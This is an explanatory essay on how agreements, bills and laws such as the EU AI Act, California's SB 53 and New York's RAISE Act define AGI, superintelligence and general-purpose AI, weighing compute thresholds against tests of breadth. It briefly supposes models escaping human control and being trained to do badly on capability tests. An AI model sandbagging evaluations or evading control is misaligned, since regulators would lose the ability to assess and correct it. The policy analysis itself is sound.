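The best-known legal threshold based on AGI was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main investor. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. According to leaked documents, the companies had also defined AGI as AI that could earn $100 billion. *Keep the Future Human* describes this as revenue, while other reports describe it as profit.

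An accountant can check a figure like that, but it measures sales, not breadth. A specialised system that designed a hugely profitable drug could reach it, while a far more general system that was free to use might never reach it. OpenAI also stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement to rely partly on dates, even though both had a strong interest in defining AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any released after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

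The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute also published that October, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is clear enough for a petition, but a regulator would have to decide what "essentially all" means. If a system far surpassed everyone at 90% of cognitive tasks but was hopeless at the rest, its developer could argue that the ban didn't apply.

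US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended surroundings, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and could potentially change itself in ways that let it escape human control. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to meet these conditions.

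The bill's definition is much closer to Aguirre's overlap than to the Statement on Superintelligence. Its performance threshold is also surprisingly low, because a system only has to match people to meet it. Most writers would call such a system AGI.

Treaty drafts also have to specify what remains legal. They commonly ban training runs above a certain amount of computation and let an international body exempt fields it considers safe, such as medical technology. That helps useful specialised systems, but, as with the models trained for programming contests, a system may be able to do much more than its stated purpose. Aguirre expects that under a limit on computation, some developers would use half their allowance for general training and the other half for one speciality. He also recognises that an expert virology system could be dangerous even if it were narrow and did nothing on its own,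 and he would put such a system in a higher tier.

In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The summary in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) and the long extracts in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* contain no definition of super intelligence. The commitments cover "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". They include monitoring in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so the accord has more in common with the companies' lists of dangers than its title suggests. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't specify a single testing method.

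An executive order that Trump signed the same day does define "Super Intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter, the term for now has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A spam filter can qualify. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could put into law. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. Used this way, the term is a new name for all AI, so it can't serve as a threshold.

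Another American order keeps the threshold secret. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that government agencies will develop a confidential benchmark that the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as "frontier". Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't train their models for it, but outsiders also can't check whether it measures anything sensible.

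### Would these rules catch a broad but average system?

A hypothetical system called Polymath could do the work of 800 occupations through a computer, each as well as the median professional. It could work alone for weeks. Its range of skills would be far broader than any person's, but in every occupation half the professionals would be better.

| Rule | Would it catch Polymath? | Why |
|---|---|---|
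| OpenAI's High thresholds | Perhaps | An average biologist might give a novice meaningful help with a known threat |
| OpenAI's Critical thresholds | Probably not | It is not exceptional at weapons, hacking or AI research |
| Aguirre's strictest rules | No, if "high" means expert level | It has the autonomy and generality, but only average intelligence in his sense |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles | They would show its breadth | A regulator would still have to attach a rule to the profile |
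| The reported $100 billion definition | It depends on sales | The figure doesn't measure breadth |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Many people outperform it at each task |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's definition | Probably, if it could change itself | It matches people in most domains and works autonomously |
| The executive order's definition | Yes | The definition covers nearly all AI |

The three rules that use the word "superintelligence" set three different thresholds. The bill's definition works best here because it requires breadth and autonomy without requiring the system to outperform experts.

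Polymath might meet OpenAI's High threshold, but only because of its skill in biology. The developer could then bring it back below the threshold by removing the dangerous biology from its training data, without affecting its ability to do the other 799 occupations. Polymath could still run the fraud without accomplices. Because it could do so many kinds of work, a company might also hand over whole departments to thousands of copies of it, leaving nobody who understood how the parts fitted together.

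Whether that justifies special safeguards is debatable. A system that is average at everything might mostly be useful for office work, and Aguirre deliberately treats systems that are general and autonomous but weak more leniently. But a regulator should at least know that such a system exists.

A regulator could measure how general a system is by drawing 50 occupations at random from a list of several hundred and testing whether the system reaches the median professional's level in each. If the system would reach that level in 80% of the full list, its score on the sample would usually fall within about 11 percentage points of 80%. This is accurate enough to distinguish it from a system that would reach that level in only 50%. The regulator might then require an independent audit of any system that scores above, say, 60% and can work unsupervised for more than a day.

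Like other tests based on human work, this one would miss abilities for which no occupation exists.

### Crude lines and graded rules

A limit on computation is a crude threshold, but it is easier to check than a test of intelligence. Aguirre distinguishes development that governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from development they should manage. For a prohibition he wants definitions "as crisp as possible", so he proposes two such limits rather than a test. The first is 10²⁷ calculations for everything that goes into a model's output, including its training, and the second is 10²⁰ calculations a second for running it.

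Inspectors can count calculations more easily than they can measure generality. Very few companies make the specialised chips that do these calculations, and the chips can include hardware that reports their location or limits how they connect to one another. A cap on computation also exempts most specialised systems without requiring a definition of "narrow". By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 needed.

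A numerical threshold is also harder to weaken. When a threshold depends on judging whether a model can attack "many" systems, a company with billions of dollars at stake will find reasons to say that its model falls just short. It can also reword the threshold. A government could still raise a numerical cap under pressure, but everyone would see the change.

The main objection to a cap on computation is that computation is a poor proxy for danger and gets worse with time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If the same is true of general systems, the requirement falls by a factor of about 98 in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). After five years, a cap of 10²⁷ calculations would allow a system that would have taken nearly 10²⁹ when the cap began. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would come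 to cover much more ordinary hardware.

Graded rules suit a continuum better than a single threshold. If a regulator's test has an error of three points and the only threshold is 70, two identical systems could score 69 and 71, and one would be legal and the other banned. With several tiers, the same error would lead only to an extra audit. Graded rules can also take into account how a system is used and leave useful general systems on the market. But five tiers have four boundaries, companies can lobby over each one, and someone has to keep all the tests up to date.

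The choice should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a company misclassifies a mediocre legal assistant, the regulator can correct the error the next year, but people may never recover from losing control of a system that can outthink all of them. That is a good argument for a crude cap set well below the level anyone fears, even though it will block some harmless systems. Aguirre also supports a stricter plan called *A Narrow Path*, which would put all the most advanced development under one international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

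Below the cap, the companies' lists are still the best tool for dangers that people already understand, because a threshold for biological weapons can lead directly to safeguards against them. A count of occupations would add the breadth that those lists leave out. The rules should also apply to a whole product as well as to each model inside it, because a developer could otherwise connect 800 specialist models, each under every limit, and sell the result as one Polymath.

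## How do laws define general-purpose AI?

Laws on advanced AI mostly treat generality as something a model either has or lacks. The EU's AI Act first separates general models from other models and then identifies the most capable general ones, relying heavily on the amount of training computation in both steps. California's SB 53 also has a yes-or-no test of generality, while New York's legislature passed a bill without one. None of these definitions distinguishes today's chat models from a system far more general than humans, and a dangerous specialised model could fall outside all of them.

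### The European definition

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on companies that offer a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU. A model must meet four conditions to count as general-purpose under Article 3(63).

- It displays "significant generality".
- It can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".
- Developers can build it into a variety of other systems or applications.
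- It is past the stage of research, development and prototyping.

The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range, but its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, give some guidance. Under Recital 98, a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

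Companies needed something easier to check. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission said that a precise list of tasks and capabilities wasn't feasible, and instead set an "indicative criterion" with two parts. The model's training must have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, and the model must be able to generate language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video.

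The figure of 10²³ comes from the billion parameters in recital 98. A common rule of thumb is

training computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With a billion parameters, 10²³ operations are enough for about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's draft had a lower figure of 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out in a comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were unrepresentative, because universities and nonprofits had trained them only for research.

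The second part of the criterion concerns generality more directly. The Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce so many different pictures.

A model that meets the criterion is still not a general-purpose AI model in the exceptional case where it can't do a wide range of tasks, and a model that can do a wide range of tasks may be one even if it fails the criterion. The Commission's worked examples show how these exceptions are meant to apply.

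| Model | Training computation | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes, because it produces text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Composes songs from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech | No, if it can only make music |
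| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Models the weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

Five of the six models used the same amount of computation, so computation doesn't distinguish the general one from the other four. The type of output rules out the chess and weather models. To exclude the transcription and songwriting models, someone has to judge that their abilities are too limited. The guidelines contain no test for that judgment, though the Commission may consider benchmarks in future.

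Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a company gives its own general model extra training in one field, the Commission treats the result as the same model. OpenAI's contest model o1-ioi would therefore count as part of o1, which makes sense because it probably kept much of o1's range. A different company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

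Providers of general-purpose AI models must document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them in full, including with fines. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of "significant generality".

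### Systemic risk

The Act has a second category for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts, since companies plan runs this large in advance.

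A provider can argue that its model is an exception and lacks such capabilities. But the European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. The provider of such a model still has to do the extra work, which includes testing the model against deliberate attempts to misuse it, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

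The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists some of the criteria, such as the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the types of input and output, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The full list, in Annex XIII of the Act, adds the number of tasks a model can do without additional training and how well it adapts to new ones. These last two criteria are the closest the Act comes to treating generality as a matter of degree, but the Act gives no figures for them, and the Commission weighs them alongside the others.

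The number of users might become more important. A study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, proposes it as a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This indicator makes sense for harms that come from widespread use, but a very popular model can be much narrower than an obscure one.

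"High-impact" is also a relative standard, because the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as the best models improve. If the leading models became ten times broader than humanity, they would be in the same category as the leading models of 2025.

### What computation tracks and what it misses

The JRC commissioned six studies on these definitions from outside experts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reasons for using training computation as a threshold. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets, and it tracks cost, so the rules fall on the companies with the most money. It is also related to what models can do. As training computation increases, language models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way, and their average scores across many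 benchmarks tend to rise. Computation is a much less reliable guide to performance on any individual task.

Even so, computation does not measure generality. It seems to work as a measure for language models because predicting a broad range of text takes many different skills, so a model that gets better at it tends to become more general. This does not hold when the training data is narrower. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both as training computation, but the program would have played only Go however much computation DeepMind had used.

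Computation is also an imperfect guide to capability. Erben and colleagues mention a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much computation as its original training. Models can also improve by reasoning for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total, and more efficient methods weaken the link between computation and capability each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more computation doesn't necessarily mean more risk. The evidence supports this claim, although Cohere develops AI models and would have to comply with such thresholds.

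Erben and colleagues conclude that computation is best for identifying the ten to twenty most advanced models, rather than for tracking a particular level of capability over time. They recommend raising the threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the lower figure also includes older models that probably don't pose such risks. Their conclusion supports using computation in Article 51, where the aim is to identify the most advanced models. It gives less support for using the 10²³ figure to decide whether a model is general at all.

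### Testing for generality

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the JRC, describes how a regulator could test generality directly. One of its authors is Hernández-Orallo, whose measure of generality appeared earlier. The procedure has four steps.

1. Decide exactly what to test, including which tools the model may use. A model with a calculator or web search can do things that it can't do alone.
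2. Exclude any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be spoken or consist of a few examples.
3. Measure the model in four areas: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The score in each area is the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, as in the ADeLe method.
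4. Combine the scores, either by averaging them or by counting how many areas reach a pass mark.

Burden and colleagues think these four areas are the minimum for a general-purpose AI model, but accept that another choice could be defensible. The four come from a list of 14, which also includes planning, navigation, social interaction and physical movement.

They tried the method on 15 language models and left regulators to choose the pass mark. The next table shows how many of the models pass at different marks, based on their average scores.

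| Pass mark | Models that pass, out of 15 | Highest-scoring model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 | DeepSeek's smallest distilled model (2.85) |
| 3.5 | 8 | DeepSeek's smallest distilled model (2.85) |
| 4.0 | 4 | GPT-4o (3.90) |
| 4.5 | 1 | OpenAI o1-mini (4.44) |

These counts depend heavily on the pass mark and not at all on the type of average. Burden and colleagues think a pass mark of about 4.0 matches people's intuitions, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that should pass, but by their own figures it scores just below 4.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, scores 2.30 and fails at every mark in the table, although most people would say it can do a wide range of tasks.

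A deeper problem may be that a pass mark as high as 4.0 limits the number of regulated models by requiring more capability, not more breadth. Burden and colleagues suggest adjusting the scale so that one person in 10 can solve a problem at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on. Only one person in 10,000 could then solve a problem at level 4, which is a much higher standard than the law's word "competently" suggests.

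The results also show that more training computation does not guarantee a higher test score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Erben and colleagues put its training at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. It scored 3.73, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored 4.13.

In another JRC study, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose identifying the "most advanced" models by combining each model's scores on varied benchmarks into one figure and comparing it with a reference model's. They recommend updating the method every six months. This method should be good at identifying the leading models but, like the common factor in benchmark scores, it wouldn't show how broad they are.

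### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad dataset, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is also a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places the heaviest duties on frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

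Those companies have to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. All developers of frontier models have to publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 has no test of generality. It covers any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and some models trained on such a model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, partly by adding the $500 million revenue test.

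| | Test of generality | Main size test | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Significant generality" and a wide range of tasks | 10²³ operations as a guide, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Broad data, general output and a wide range of tasks | 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| New York's bill as passed in June 2025 | None | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training such models |

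The New York bill as passed would cover a chess program that cost $200 million and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but the other two laws would not. Such coverage would make little sense for a chess program, though it may be quite sensible for a specialised model that designs viruses.

California's revenue test has little to do with what a model can do. If two companies released identical models, the one with $600 million in revenue would have to publish a risk plan and the one with $400 million wouldn't. The test does spare small companies, and a company's accounts are easier to check than its models.

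### Four systems under two laws

Suppose four companies each have over $500 million in revenue and offer one AI system in both the EU and California. One is a chat model similar to today's best. Another is a genome model that learned from the DNA of many species and can write new sequences. The last, called Broad, communicates in ordinary language and can learn ten times as many kinds of task as humanity can with its tools.

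| System | Training computation | Under the EU's AI Act | Under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 2 × 10²⁶ | General-purpose, presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Not a foundation model |
| Genome model | 2 × 10²⁴ | Probably not general-purpose | Not a frontier model |
| Broad | 2 × 10²⁶ | General-purpose, presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |

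Both laws put the chat model and Broad in their strictest category, with the same labels and duties. Developers have to assess the risks of each system, which gives some protection, since a good assessment of Broad would probably find something alarming. But neither definition requires anyone to find out how broad a system is, and the duties were written with chat models in mind.

Broad would be a harder case if better methods let its developer train it with only 10²⁴ operations. In the EU it would still be a general-purpose AI model, and the Commission could classify it as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. SB 53 doesn't allow classification by capabilities, so Broad would not be a frontier model in California until lawmakers changed the definition. The law requires a state agency to recommend updates every year.

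The genome model would pose the opposite problem if it could redesign a virus to spread more easily. In the EU it fails the indicative criterion because it generates DNA rather than language, images or video. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to general-purpose AI models, so the Commission can't classify a specialised model as posing systemic risk, however dangerous it is. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output to consider, but only for models that have already qualified as general-purpose.

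But a regulator could argue that the genome model performs a wide range of distinct tasks, since it can predict the effects of mutations, design genes and identify species. The company would answer that these are all one task, predicting DNA. As Burden and colleagues note, what counts as a task and what counts as a wide range have to be decided together, and the Act leaves both open.

SB 53 does not cover the genome model, whether or not it is general, because it is too small by a factor of 50. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in making biological weapons, but the law addresses this danger only when it comes from a very large general model.

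An earlier American rule covered specialised models of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The genome model would have exceeded that lower threshold by a factor of 20. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

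The EU's category also applies to models rather than whole products, so a Polymath made of 800 specialist models might contain no general-purpose AI model.

### Fixed cut-offs or graded categories

A fixed cut-off gives companies and regulators more certainty than graded categories based on tests. A company can estimate its training compute by multiplying the planned number of parameters by the amount of training data and then by six, so it knows which rules are likely to apply before it spends any money. It can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests also cost more to run, and a developer might train its model to do badly on them. The European Commission chose a criterion that is simple to check partly because so many companies, including small ones, have to apply it.

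Even a numerical threshold leaves some uncertainty. Developers can estimate training computation from the hardware they used or from the model's design, and Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One method could give 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the other 1.12 × 10²⁵, which are on opposite sides of the threshold for systemic risk. They propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in this example, which would put the model just below the threshold.

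Fixed numerical thresholds also go out of date. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology for advanced AI, gives the example of US export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The initial threshold was 195 million operations a second, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade as ordinary computers caught up. AI thresholds could go out of date even faster. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, frontier models would use ten times as much computation as a threshold set at today's frontier in about a year and a half.

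A graded law could count how many of the 14 abilities on the JRC's longer list a model shows at a set standard. It could then require only documentation for a model with four, independent testing for one with eight and an outside audit for one with twelve. But all 14 are human abilities, so Broad could score no higher than 14, whatever else it could do.

A law could also use the amount of computation only to determine which companies must test their models, and base their other obligations on the test results. Small firms would still know their category from a number, and only the companies with the largest budgets would face some uncertainty about theirs.

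The EU could do part of this without a new law. The Commission can already add benchmarks and indicators to Article 51, which under recital 111 should be "strong predictors of generality". It could publish a breadth score for each model with systemic risk and use it when deciding how closely to examine the model. But the Commission can't bring specialised models into a category that the Act reserves for general ones, so covering the genome model would probably take a separate rule for biological models, with its own lower threshold, as in Biden's order.
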